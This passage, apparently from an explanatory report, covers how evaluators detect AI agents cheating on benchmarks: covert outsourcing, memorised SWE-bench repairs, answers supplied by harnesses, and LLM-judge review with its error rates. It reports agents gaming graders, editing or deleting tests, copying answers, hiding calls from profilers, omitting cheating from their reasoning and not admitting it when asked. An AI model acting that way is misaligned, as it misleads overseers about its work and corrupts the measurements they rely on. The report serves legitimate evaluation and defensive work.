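Their audit instructions call this "teacher authorization", a teacher being a model whose output another model learns from. The violations listed include using an unapproved service, running an unapproved model locally, and passing off a different-sized model's answers as the student model's own. The auditor needs the address of the service, the name of the model, the scripts or logs of the calls, and the information attached to the data. If the agent runs the teacher on its own machine, there is no bill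 to check, though the download may appear in the network records. PostTrainBench's rules allow agents to download models for testing, so a download alone would prove little under those rules.

*MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for multimodal models, records exposure, confirmed access and improper use separately. But each score is an average of three runs, and the reported audit covers only one of them for each agent on each test, so a clean audit would leave the other two unexamined.

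### Passing requests to another model

Sometimes an agent has to deliver a running service instead of a file of weights. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave agents two hours to make a particular language model answer requests as fast as possible on one GPU. The rules banned passing requests to an outside service or swapping in another model.

Comparing weights might not help here, because the correct model could be on the disk while the agent's server sends every question elsewhere. *InferenceBench* also tests accuracy, requiring at least 95% of the original model's score on 500 questions. That may catch a smaller, faster model, but a stronger outside model would pass easily. An overseer would do better to inspect the server's code and network connections, or cut off the network and see whether the server still answers. Statistical tests can also help identify which model produced the replies.

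An LLM judge examined each run's transcript, server logs and surrounding files, and flagged 11 of 180 runs (6.1%). These include other violations, such as returning text prepared in advance, so the rate of outsourcing may be lower. In a human check of 50 runs, the judge raised no false alarms and missed one violation, but the sample contained too few violations to reliably estimate what share the judge would catch.

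### Calling a library instead of writing the code

Agents in *InferenceBench* submitted vLLM, an existing program for running language models, in 169 of the 180 runs. The instructions explicitly allowed existing software, so finding vLLM in a submission was no evidence of cheating. It would be strong evidence if the task were to write such a program from scratch.

GPU-kernel tasks often require new code. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already includes fast routines for common operations, and the model's task is to write faster ones. According to *InferenceBench*, frontier models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the kernels in KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark of this kind. A model that can't write a competitive kernel may instead call PyTorch's routine and present the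 result as its own.

The simplest trace is an import statement, the line of code that loads a library. In the chessboard task, a line importing the constraint solver would be strong evidence that the agent had planned to use it. For kernels, a PyTorch import is less clear evidence, because a submission may need PyTorch to receive its inputs and return results. The overseer has to check whether PyTorch also did the calculation. An agent can hide the call by loading the library indirectly, but a profiler, which lists the routines that run on the GPU, may still reveal it.

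A submitted kernel can also avoid the calculation by returning a stored result. If the grader computes the correct answer first and leaves it in memory, the kernel might return that answer and appear extraordinarily fast. Overseers can guard against this by running the kernel on new inputs before calculating the correct answers, and by clearing any memory it could reuse.

An impossible-looking speedup can have other causes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI's system for speeding up GPU kernels. It achieved a hundredfold speedup by exploiting the evaluation code to bypass the correctness check. That is grader gaming, unless a stored result or a banned library supplied the output. The speedup looks the same either way, so an overseer has to see where the submitted kernel's output came from to tell which happened.

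## Memorised and supplied answers in competitive programming

An agent may already have the answer when it starts work, either memorised in training or supplied by its harness. Programming contests are a good place to look for memorised answers. Entrants get a written problem and submit a program, which the contest site runs on test inputs, so there is little dispute about whether a solution works. Every problem has a date, and sites such as Codeforces also rate its difficulty. After a contest, Codeforces publishes the entrants' programs, which can end up in the web data that developers use for training.

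A model's training data mostly stops at a cutoff date, so the model could have memorised solutions from contests before that date but not from later ones. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the contest dates already separate the problems into two groups, which can be compared without retraining a model.

### The cutoff test

The cutoff test compares how often a model solves problems from before and after its cutoff, holding difficulty fixed. Suppose a model tries 200 problems from each period:

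| Period | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cutoff | 120 of 150 (80%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |
| After the cutoff | 35 of 50 (70%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 65 of 200 (32.5%) |

The overall solve rate is 35 percentage points lower on the later set, mostly because that set has more hard problems. Among problems of the same difficulty, the rate falls by only 10 points, and memorisation might explain that part.

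Researchers usually make this adjustment with a logistic regression. It uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log(odds of solving) = a + b × hard + c × after

Here "hard" is 1 for hard problems and 0 for easy ones, and "after" is 1 for problems published after the cutoff and 0 for earlier ones. The odds for an easy, early problem are 4 to 1. A hard problem has 0.107 times the odds of an easy one from the same period, and a late problem has 0.583 times the odds of an early one of the same difficulty. With only 400 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.583 figure runs from about 0.35 to 0.97, so the real effect could be very small.

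### GPT-4 on old and new problems

In March 2023, the machine-learning engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. This split is very unlikely to be luck, but with so few problems it's hard to rule out that the recent ones were harder.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, later retitled *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, did a much larger test. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the models' September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, as a rough measure of how many copies of its solution a model might have seen. Their regression has this form:

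log(odds of passing a test case) = b₀ + b₁D + b₂G + A(c₀ + c₁D + c₂G)

D is the problem's difficulty, G is the logarithm of its GitHub count, and A is 1 for problems from after the cutoff and 0 for earlier ones. If the models had memorised solutions, a higher GitHub count should help them only on the earlier problems.

That is what happened with GPT-4. Each one-unit rise in G multiplied its odds of passing a test case by 1.045 before the cutoff and by 1.000 after it. The effect before the cutoff is small and would raise a 50% pass rate to about 51%. The 95% interval for the effect after the cutoff is 0.986 to 1.014, which excludes 1.045. But these intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats test cases as independent, and a program that passes one test will often pass the others.

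This comparison is more convincing than a fall in the solve rate alone. If the new problems were just harder, GPT-4 would solve fewer of them, but there would be no obvious reason for the GitHub count to stop correlating with the solve rate.

Other results were less clear. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the GitHub effect only shrank after the cutoff, from 1.025 to 1.014. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, neither model solved any problems published after the cutoff, so the regression couldn't estimate a GitHub effect for those problems. When Roberts and colleagues asked for problems' titles, the models did no better on problems with higher GitHub counts. Pass rates were lower on harder problems both before and after the cutoff, so memory can't fully explain GPT-4's results on the older problems.

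### LiveCodeBench and its successors

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) turned the cutoff test into a benchmark, *LiveCodeBench*. They collected 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded each contest's date so that an evaluator could score a model only on problems published after its cutoff, or after its release if the developer hadn't published a cutoff. DeepSeek's model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, around the time of its release. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was November 2023, and its score fell on problems from that month onwards.

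Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, used harder contests and left out LeetCode, which they considered especially prone to contamination. They captured each problem during the live contest, before anyone had posted a solution. They grouped the problems by Elo rating, where a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating matches their own. No model they tested solved any problem rated above 3000. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of those rated between 2000 and 3000. But o4-mini came out after they had collected the problems, so the benchmark's usual protection against memorisation doesn't apply to that score.

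Scores have risen a lot since then. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini-high at 2116, while Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, a third-party tracker, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887.

Neither LiveCodeBench nor LiveCodeBench Pro now offers a ready-made way to compare the newest models' scores on problems published before and after their training cutoffs. LiveCodeBench's latest version stops at problems from 2025, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page gives Claude Fable 5.1 the highest score, 90.52%, as of September 2026. The last public problem set for LiveCodeBench Pro covers July to September 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code-generation research. An evaluator testing a 2026 model would therefore have to collect newer contest problems and make the same comparison. SWE-rebench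 and SWE-bench-Live still add new tasks, but those tasks involve software repair.

The cleanest results come from models that enter a contest while it is running, because the problems are new and the models can't have memorised the solutions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes Ultra-CC, a system that competed live during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human, under the same time limits and internet restrictions. AI systems also achieved strong results on new problems at the 2025 ICPC, the leading university programming contest, and at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

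A model can still use techniques it learned from older problems. Zheng and colleagues found that models did best on problems where they could combine well-known pieces of code, which appear word for word in training data. Human contestants also bring memorised or ready-made code, so few people would call this cheating.

### Other reasons for a drop

Even when a researcher compares problems with the same difficulty rating, the later ones may be harder for models, because contest sites base these ratings on how people perform. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's own rating fell to around 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the grader. If contests after the cutoff had more of these, a model's score could fall even though the problems' average difficulty rating stayed the same.

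Cutoffs are also less sharp than the test assumes. GPT-4's developers acknowledged training it on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which tests factual knowledge, found that some models' scores started to fall before their cutoffs, probably because the training data contained less about the final months. A gradual decline around the cutoff is therefore harder to interpret than a sudden drop.

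The same comparison works outside programming, as long as the questions have dates. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on questions about events and found that accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher when the outcome was known before a model's cutoff. On the 94 clean questions out of 208, Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. With so few questions, some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

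Even a clear drop is evidence about the whole set of problems. It can't show which of the model's correct answers came from memory.

### Testing whether a model knows the order of a test

A test whose problems were all published at once has no later problems to compare with. Its publishers can add a marker to the text so that developers know to leave it out of training, but BIG-bench had such markers and still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

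*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the order of the questions to detect whether a model trained on a test. The the method applies when the published order is arbitrary, meaning that every order of the questions was equally likely. Statisticians call such a dataset exchangeable. There is no reason for a model that has never seen the test to assign the published order a higher probability than any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and so assign the published order a higher probability.

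The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Join the questions in their published order and get the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions many times and get the same figure for each shuffled text.
3. Count the shuffles that the model finds likelier than the published order.
4. Calculate p = (k + 1) / (m + 1), where k is that count and m is the number of shuffles.

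If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to any of the 99 shuffles, p = 1/100. For an exchangeable test that the model has never seen, a result that low would happen by chance only 1% of the time. But p cannot go below 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles, so very strong evidence would take an enormous number of them. A low p also requires the published order to score higher than nearly every shuffle, and a model may assign some shuffles a high probability for unrelated reasons, such as similar questions landing next to each other.

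Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which splits the test into groups of neighbouring questions and shuffles within each group. For each group, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of groups)

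With 50 groups, an average difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, t is about 2.8 and p is about 0.003. A slight preference for the published order in most groups can add up to strong evidence, even if no single group would be convincing.

To see how well this works, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most of about 1,000 questions or fewer. They included each test set between 1 and 100 times. The second version of the test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, with a p-value below one in a billion, but missed all three sets that appeared once. In a further experiment, it detected some sets that appeared twice but became reliable only at around four copies.

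They also checked several public models against eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread contamination. The lowest p-value for a single benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, but they cautioned that one low value is not surprising among so many tests.

The method needs the model's probabilities for text that the overseer supplies, so it won't work on a service that returns only written answers. It also gives false alarms if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example when the questions are numbered. Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, as a control. It had never seen the benchmarks, so a higher probability for the published order would show that something was wrong with the test. They set aside 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, a large exam benchmark, after control models failed the test on them.

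*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Gemma. One flagged dataset, XQuAD, groups several questions around the same passage. A model might assign a higher probability to the dataset's original order simply because it keeps related questions together, so I'm wary of treating this result as proof of memorisation.

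Contest archives have a similar issue, because they usually list each round's problems from easiest to hardest. A model may also have learned the solutions from separate blog posts and code repositories without seeing the benchmark file. The order test would miss this, and it is probably a common way for contest solutions to get into training data.

### Remembered repairs in SWE-bench

Blocking the web and the Git history during a run doesn't stop a model from using repairs it memorised in training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed repair. The best model was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but no model exceeded 53% on tasks from other popular projects. The gap remained after Liang and colleagues excluded reports that mentioned file paths or import statements.

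A model could name the right file because it knows the project well, without having seen the repair. Two further tests looked for the repair itself. In one, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human repair had changed and asked models to write them again. Up to 34.9% of the five-token sequences in the models' versions matched the human code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects and on outside benchmarks. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

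In the other test, models were given only the code just before each repaired passage and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some repairs are short and predictable, and because Liang and colleagues ran the test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison to show how often a model would match a repair it had not seen.

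Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether memory raises models' SWE-bench scores. They disguised the benchmark's projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting some of it to do the same thing differently. Four recent models' solve rates then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, they also applied it to tasks created after the models' release. The models solved about as many of those with the disguise as without it, although they needed more steps. This suggests that familiarity with the original projects had raised the SWE-bench scores.

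The models spent most of the extra steps exploring the project, so they may have remembered where things were more often than they remembered the repairs. But in a separate experiment, human experts revealed each bug report a little at a time and checked what the models could add. Every model recalled actual repair code or test details for more than 18% of tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same. It had used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the exact repair. This showed that the model had memorised the repair, but not that it would use that memory when working normally.

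OpenAI also found a more direct clue when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, including the one where the model recalled the unmentioned parameter. If a test depends on a detail that nobody could reasonably guess, a pass suggests that the model had seen the answer. Such flawed tasks are useless for measuring skill, but overseers could use them to look for memorisation.

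OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the tasks were broken, for example by tests that rejected correct solutions.

Remembering a repair still isn't disobedience unless the rules exclude remembered answers.

### Answers supplied by the harness

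A harness can also supply an answer that the model neither remembered nor looked for. The 2026 Meerkat audit, by the group DebugML, found this in the top submission for USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) problems on HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents. USACO is a programming contest for school students. The audit found the same thing in the top three agents on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work on the command line. In all, harnesses had supplied correct answers in more than 1,000 transcripts.

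The audit also confirmed 28 task-level cases across six benchmarks, in which the model itself took a shortcut. Responsibility is different when the harness puts the answer in the model's instructions, because the model may reasonably treat that answer as permitted. The developer who submits the score is then presenting outside work as the agent's own, whether deliberately or by mistake.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes three entrants, including OB-1 and Pilot. OB-1, developed by OpenBlock, had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent program. Terminal-Bench removed the entry, and OpenBlock then apologised publicly. Pilot, developed by QuantFlow, had uploaded each task's test folder when setting up its agent. QuantFlow called this an accident, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

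It is less clear where ForgeCode's answers came from. Its agent begins each task by writing a file of notes called AGENTS.md. Terminal-Bench found that the agent had sometimes downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in this file, and gave those attempts a score of zero. That would mean the agent fetched the answers itself, but the Meerkat audit treated them as supplied by the harness. Both could be right if one stage of the agent wrote the notes and another did the task. The second stage would then start with the answer, and an overseer would need the first stage's log to see where it came from.

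Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every successful attempt and uses an AI judge to look for shortcuts. This should catch answers that appear openly in the model's instructions. But entrants provide the transcripts themselves, so a dishonest entrant could remove the evidence. Running the same model in a plain harness is a useful further check. A much lower score there would justify a closer look, although a good harness can also raise scores legitimately.

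The cutoff test wouldn't catch a harness that supplies answers to new problems as well as old ones, because the score would stay high on both sides of the cutoff.

Harbor, a site that hosts agent tests, offers 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench 2 transcripts, most of them from DebugML, for checking AI judges. They include 469 cases of harness-level cheating, 373 of task-level shortcuts and 154 clean runs. These proportions don't show how common cheating is. With so few clean runs, a judge could look accurate by calling almost everything cheating, so its false alarms on those runs need to be checked separately.

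### Human entrants who submit a model's code

Contest sites have to detect entrants who secretly have a model write their code. A site can compare each submission with the others, since entrants who give the same problem to the same model may get similar programs. It can also compare a submission with the entrant's earlier code, or look for entrants who suddenly solve very hard problems within minutes.

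All of these signs have innocent explanations. Contest programs are often short, and many entrants use the same standard routines, so honest solutions can look alike. People also improve and change their style. An entrant who gets only the idea from a model and writes the code themselves may leave no trace in it.

Even a low rate of false alarms can cause many wrong accusations. Suppose 10,000 people enter a contest and 100 of them submit a model's code. A detector that catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 80 cheats and 99 honest entrants, so more than half of the accusations would be false. If 500 people had cheated, the same detector would flag 400 cheats and 95 honest entrants, and about one accusation in five would be false. A site therefore needs to know roughly how common cheating is, as well as its detector's accuracy, before it treats a flag as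 proof.

A contest can avoid much of this uncertainty by controlling what entrants can access, as the International Olympiad in Informatics does by restricting internet use. Online contests have much less control, because an entrant can use a second computer or a phone that the site does not monitor.

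## Reviewing transcripts with people and language models

An evaluator who runs an agent in a sandbox, unlike an online contest site, gets a transcript of the whole attempt, but reading it all is hard. In an early case study, AISI gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. Recent tests can produce far more text. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task.

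Reading a small sample is unlikely to be enough. If 1% of runs involve cheating, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 61% chance of seeing no cheating.

Some quick checks narrow the search. AISI looked for runs where the model gave the right flag almost immediately, which would have indicated a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. Keyword searches are less dependable. Dubois and colleagues tried to find refusals by searching transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed refusals that used other words. An agent can also describe copying an answer in many different ways, so evaluators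 increasingly use LLM judges for the first reading.

### How CAISI's review works

CAISI deliberately starts with criteria that are too broad. Its early judges might flag every internet search, or every success that differed from the intended solution. On the chessboard task, they would flag even a run that only looked up programming syntax. People then read the flagged runs and narrow the criteria. CAISI prefers to err this way because reviewers can discard false alarms but may never learn about a kind of cheating that no judge flags.

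This reading produces a list of categories for each benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. For the chessboard task, running the constraint solver would count, and listing the programs installed on the machine would not. An "other" category covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each judge receives the categories, the full transcript, the official score and the intended solution, such as the human repair for a SWE-bench task. CAISI added the score because judges struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded. The intended solution helped most with hacking puzzles, whose creators hide flags in many different places, so a judge without it could easily mistake a legitimate discovery for a shortcut. But an agent could also find a file of solutions written for judges,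 so CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share such files only on request or protect them in some other way.

CAISI has three models judge each transcript independently. For each category that applies, a judge gives its confidence from 1 to 10, its reasons and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also mark that the cheating led directly to a success, which separates a lookup that worked from one that failed. CAISI averages the three confidence scores and includes a detection in its published counts only if the average is at least 5, so a run with scores of 10, 2 and 2 would not count. CAISI used such disagreements between judges to find rules that needed clearer wording.

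The message numbers let a person go straight to the evidence and discourage judges from making things up. Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes describe things that are not in the transcript, and that making them cite passages reduces this. For very long runs, *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns the transcript into an account of the agent's activities, with links to the original messages.

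CAISI stores the human verdicts and reuses them to test later versions of the system. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating this test whenever the evaluator changes the judge's model, because different models can apply the same instructions differently.

Finally, the evaluator has to act on the confirmed cases. If violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding them after the test and discarding those runs by hand. If they are common, an evaluator might build a judge into the scoring to automatically mark violations as failures.

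### Measuring a judge's mistakes

If human reviewers check only the runs that a judge flags, they learn how many of its alarms are false but not how much cheating it misses. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers also read a sample of unflagged runs, ideally without knowing the judge's verdicts.

Mohl and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for cases where an agent had access to information that let it pass without doing the intended work. The models read 1,081 transcripts, and people checked 333 of them. The checked sample deliberately included many flagged transcripts, so Mohl and colleagues weighted the results to represent the full set.

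| Rule for flagging a run | Violations caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 flags it | 70% | 16% |
| Sonnet 4.6 flags it | 42% | 5% |
| Either model flags it | 75% | 20% |
| The models' average severity score is high enough | 39% | 4% |

These rules differ in how they trade missed violations against false alarms. Flagging a run when either GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 found a violation caught barely more violations than GPT-5.4 alone, and it raised false alarms to a fifth of all clean runs.

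The judges wrongly flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench. Mohl and colleagues suspect this is because looking for hidden information is part of the task. A judge needs to know which information is off limits, which a general instruction to look for leaked answers doesn't specify.

These figures may not carry over directly to covert outsourcing. The violations include exposure, such as seeing a bug report that already contained the repair, as well as use. Mohl and colleagues also made little attempt to maximize the judges' performance. On the other hand, the people checking the judges could see their verdicts, which may have increased agreement between them.

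The judges could still find behavior that the final answer would not reveal. In one CORE-Bench task, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts and report the labels on the resulting plot. It copied the labels from the plotting script's code without running any of the scripts. A Sonnet 4.6 judge cited the messages where this happened, and the human reviewer gave the case the highest severity rating.

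In a CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that had appeared in neither the prompt nor any tool output. It wrote that the key "is known to be 'Dtale'", so it had apparently remembered the key from training. Both judges noticed this, and the transcript was good evidence of where the key came from, but neither the judges nor the human reviewer was sure that using public knowledge was a violation.

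Sampling can also put a limit on how common cheating is. Suppose a share p of runs involve cheating and a reviewer catches a share s of those. The chance of finding no cheating in n randomly chosen runs is:

(1 − p × s)ⁿ

If 5% of runs involve cheating and human reviewers catch 80% of cases, the chance of finding nothing in 75 runs is about 5%. Finding no cheating in 75 runs is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%. A judge that catches only half the cases would have to review about 120 runs for the same level of evidence. Mohl and colleagues recommend these two sample sizes. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 373 runs, even with human reviewers who catch 80% of cases.

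Measuring how much a judge misses takes far more work. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement needs about 100 confirmed violations, which would mean reading around 1,000 transcripts if a tenth of them contained one. Their own study fell short of that target, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 70% catch rate runs from 58% to 84%.

### Held-out tests and file checks

Evaluators of programming tasks can also use automatic checks that work without a language model. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared two such checks with LLM judges. They gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, each in a folder that also held test inputs, their correct outputs and the script that ran the tests. An agent could copy the outputs into its program instead of solving the problem, or it could edit the tests, which is grader gaming.

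Gabor and colleagues secretly held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A program that only repeats copied outputs should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Across three commercial coding agents, 14 programs showed this pattern, but only about half had hacked the tests. Four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, and three used rules of thumb that didn't solve the problem in general.

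The held-out tests also missed some shortcuts. Three programs by Claude Code passed every visible and held-out test using rules of thumb that happened to fit the test data. In other runs, Claude copied in a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so an evaluator who reviews only successful runs would miss those attempts.

The second check flagged any change to the test files. It mostly caught Gemini deleting the test script after its correct program had passed, probably because the model had learned to clean up when it finished a task. Gemini edited the script in one run, but its final program would have passed the original tests too.

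The judges read the problem and the agent's final program. GPT-5 did well, wrongly flagging about 1% of the honest submissions by Codex and Claude Code and missing 2 of the 12 known hacks. Gabor and colleagues compare this with METR's earlier evaluation on longer and more varied tasks, where GPT-5 had the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. Twelve hacks are too few to rank the best judges. The true miss rate could also be higher, because people read only the 27 most suspicious cases and assumed the rest were honest.

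Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem whose test file contained a wrong answer. An agent that reproduced the wrong answer had to be fitting its program to the tests, but the judges hadn't seen the tests, so it looked to them like an ordinary bug. Several other judges made the same mistake on this problem, and adding judges doesn't help much when they all lack the same information.

The held-out tests have a more basic limitation in detecting covert outsourcing. They catch copied outputs, which fail on new inputs, but a complete program copied from a website or written by another model works on new inputs too and would pass every hidden test. A judge that saw only the final code would also find nothing wrong, so it would need the transcript to find out where the code came from.

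### Attempted cheating in AISI's tests

In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating in its hacking tests. An LLM judge read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions, and labelled both individual actions and whole runs. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on examples that people had found by hand.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the share of runs in which each model attempted to cheat: 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 rate is 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17% from sampling error alone. The order of the three OpenAI models could therefore easily be due to chance.

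These figures include failed attempts and attacks on computers outside the task, as well as searches for published solutions, so they are not rates of covert outsourcing. Searching online was most common with GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because its judge may have missed some cheating. That is right only if the judge missed more cheating runs than it wrongly flagged honest ones. If a judge catches a share s of cheating runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, the true rate p follows from the share of runs it flags, q:

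p = (q − f) / (s − f)

GPT-5.4's flagged share was 14.1%. If the catch rate were 80% with no false alarms, the true rate would be 17.6%. If the catch rate were 90% and the false alarm rate 5%, the true rate would be 10.7%, and the flagged share would be an overestimate. AISI's repeated work on false alarms makes its interpretation reasonable, but readers would need both error rates to correct the figures.

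AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. A denial is therefore very weak evidence that a model followed the rules, though a confession is still useful to an overseer.

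The models' reasoning was not much better as evidence. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model itself controls when it reasons at length. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Some of the reasoning was incriminating. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included a question about whether a planned action would break the rules, and the model then took a different prohibited action instead. A judge that reads only the chain of thought would miss many of these cases, so it should also read the tool calls.

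AISI reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in these results without being caught. It also acknowledges that its methods may become less effective as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

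Review after a run also comes too late to prevent harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. It has since begun to monitor evaluations while they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### How cheating changed METR's estimate

An evaluator that finds cheating has to decide how to score those runs. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on that decision. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

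| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as legitimate successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator counts runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts eight tasks that would each take a person several days. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 25% if the cheating runs count as failures, 75% if they count as successes and 50% if the evaluator discards them. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so these tasks are beyond the horizon by the first count, well within it by the second and exactly at it by the third.

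No way of handling a cheating run is neutral. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, although many of the agents that copied repairs on SWE-Bench Pro could have solved the tasks without them. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding cheating runs removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for measuring the model's limits, which is why the interval is so wide.

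METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that adds thousands of pounds when someone puts on boots.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so overt, because OpenAI's own monitoring had also caught such behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model were caught cheating much less, because that model might have become better at hiding it rather than more honest.

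### What a flag proves about one run

Suppose a judge catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. As with the detector for contest entrants, the value of a flag depends on how common cheating is. For 10,000 runs, the numbers are:

| | 1% of runs cheat | 12% of runs cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating runs | 100 | 1,200 |
| Cheating runs flagged | 90 | 1,080 |
| Honest runs flagged | 495 | 440 |
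| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 71% |

The general formula, with p, s and f as before, is:

share of flags that are right = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

The 12% column is close to AISI's rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but successful outsourcing can be much rarer. Hamin and Edelman reported looked-up solutions in 0.3% of Cybench runs, and at that rate about one flag in twenty would be correct. Mohl and colleagues also measured worse error rates than this example assumes. With the rates they measured for GPT-5.4, 4% of flags would be correct if 1% of runs involved cheating, and 37% would be correct if 12% did.

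Even in the 1% column, the judge is very useful for deciding which runs to read. A reviewer who reads the 585 flagged runs will come across 90 of the 100 cheating runs, compared with about six in 585 runs chosen at random. But an overseer who treated every flag as proof would make 495 false accusations. Automatically failing flagged runs would also lower honest agents' scores slightly. If the judge flags successes and failures equally often, an honest agent that solves 60% of its tasks would score 57%, because 5% of its successes would count as failures.

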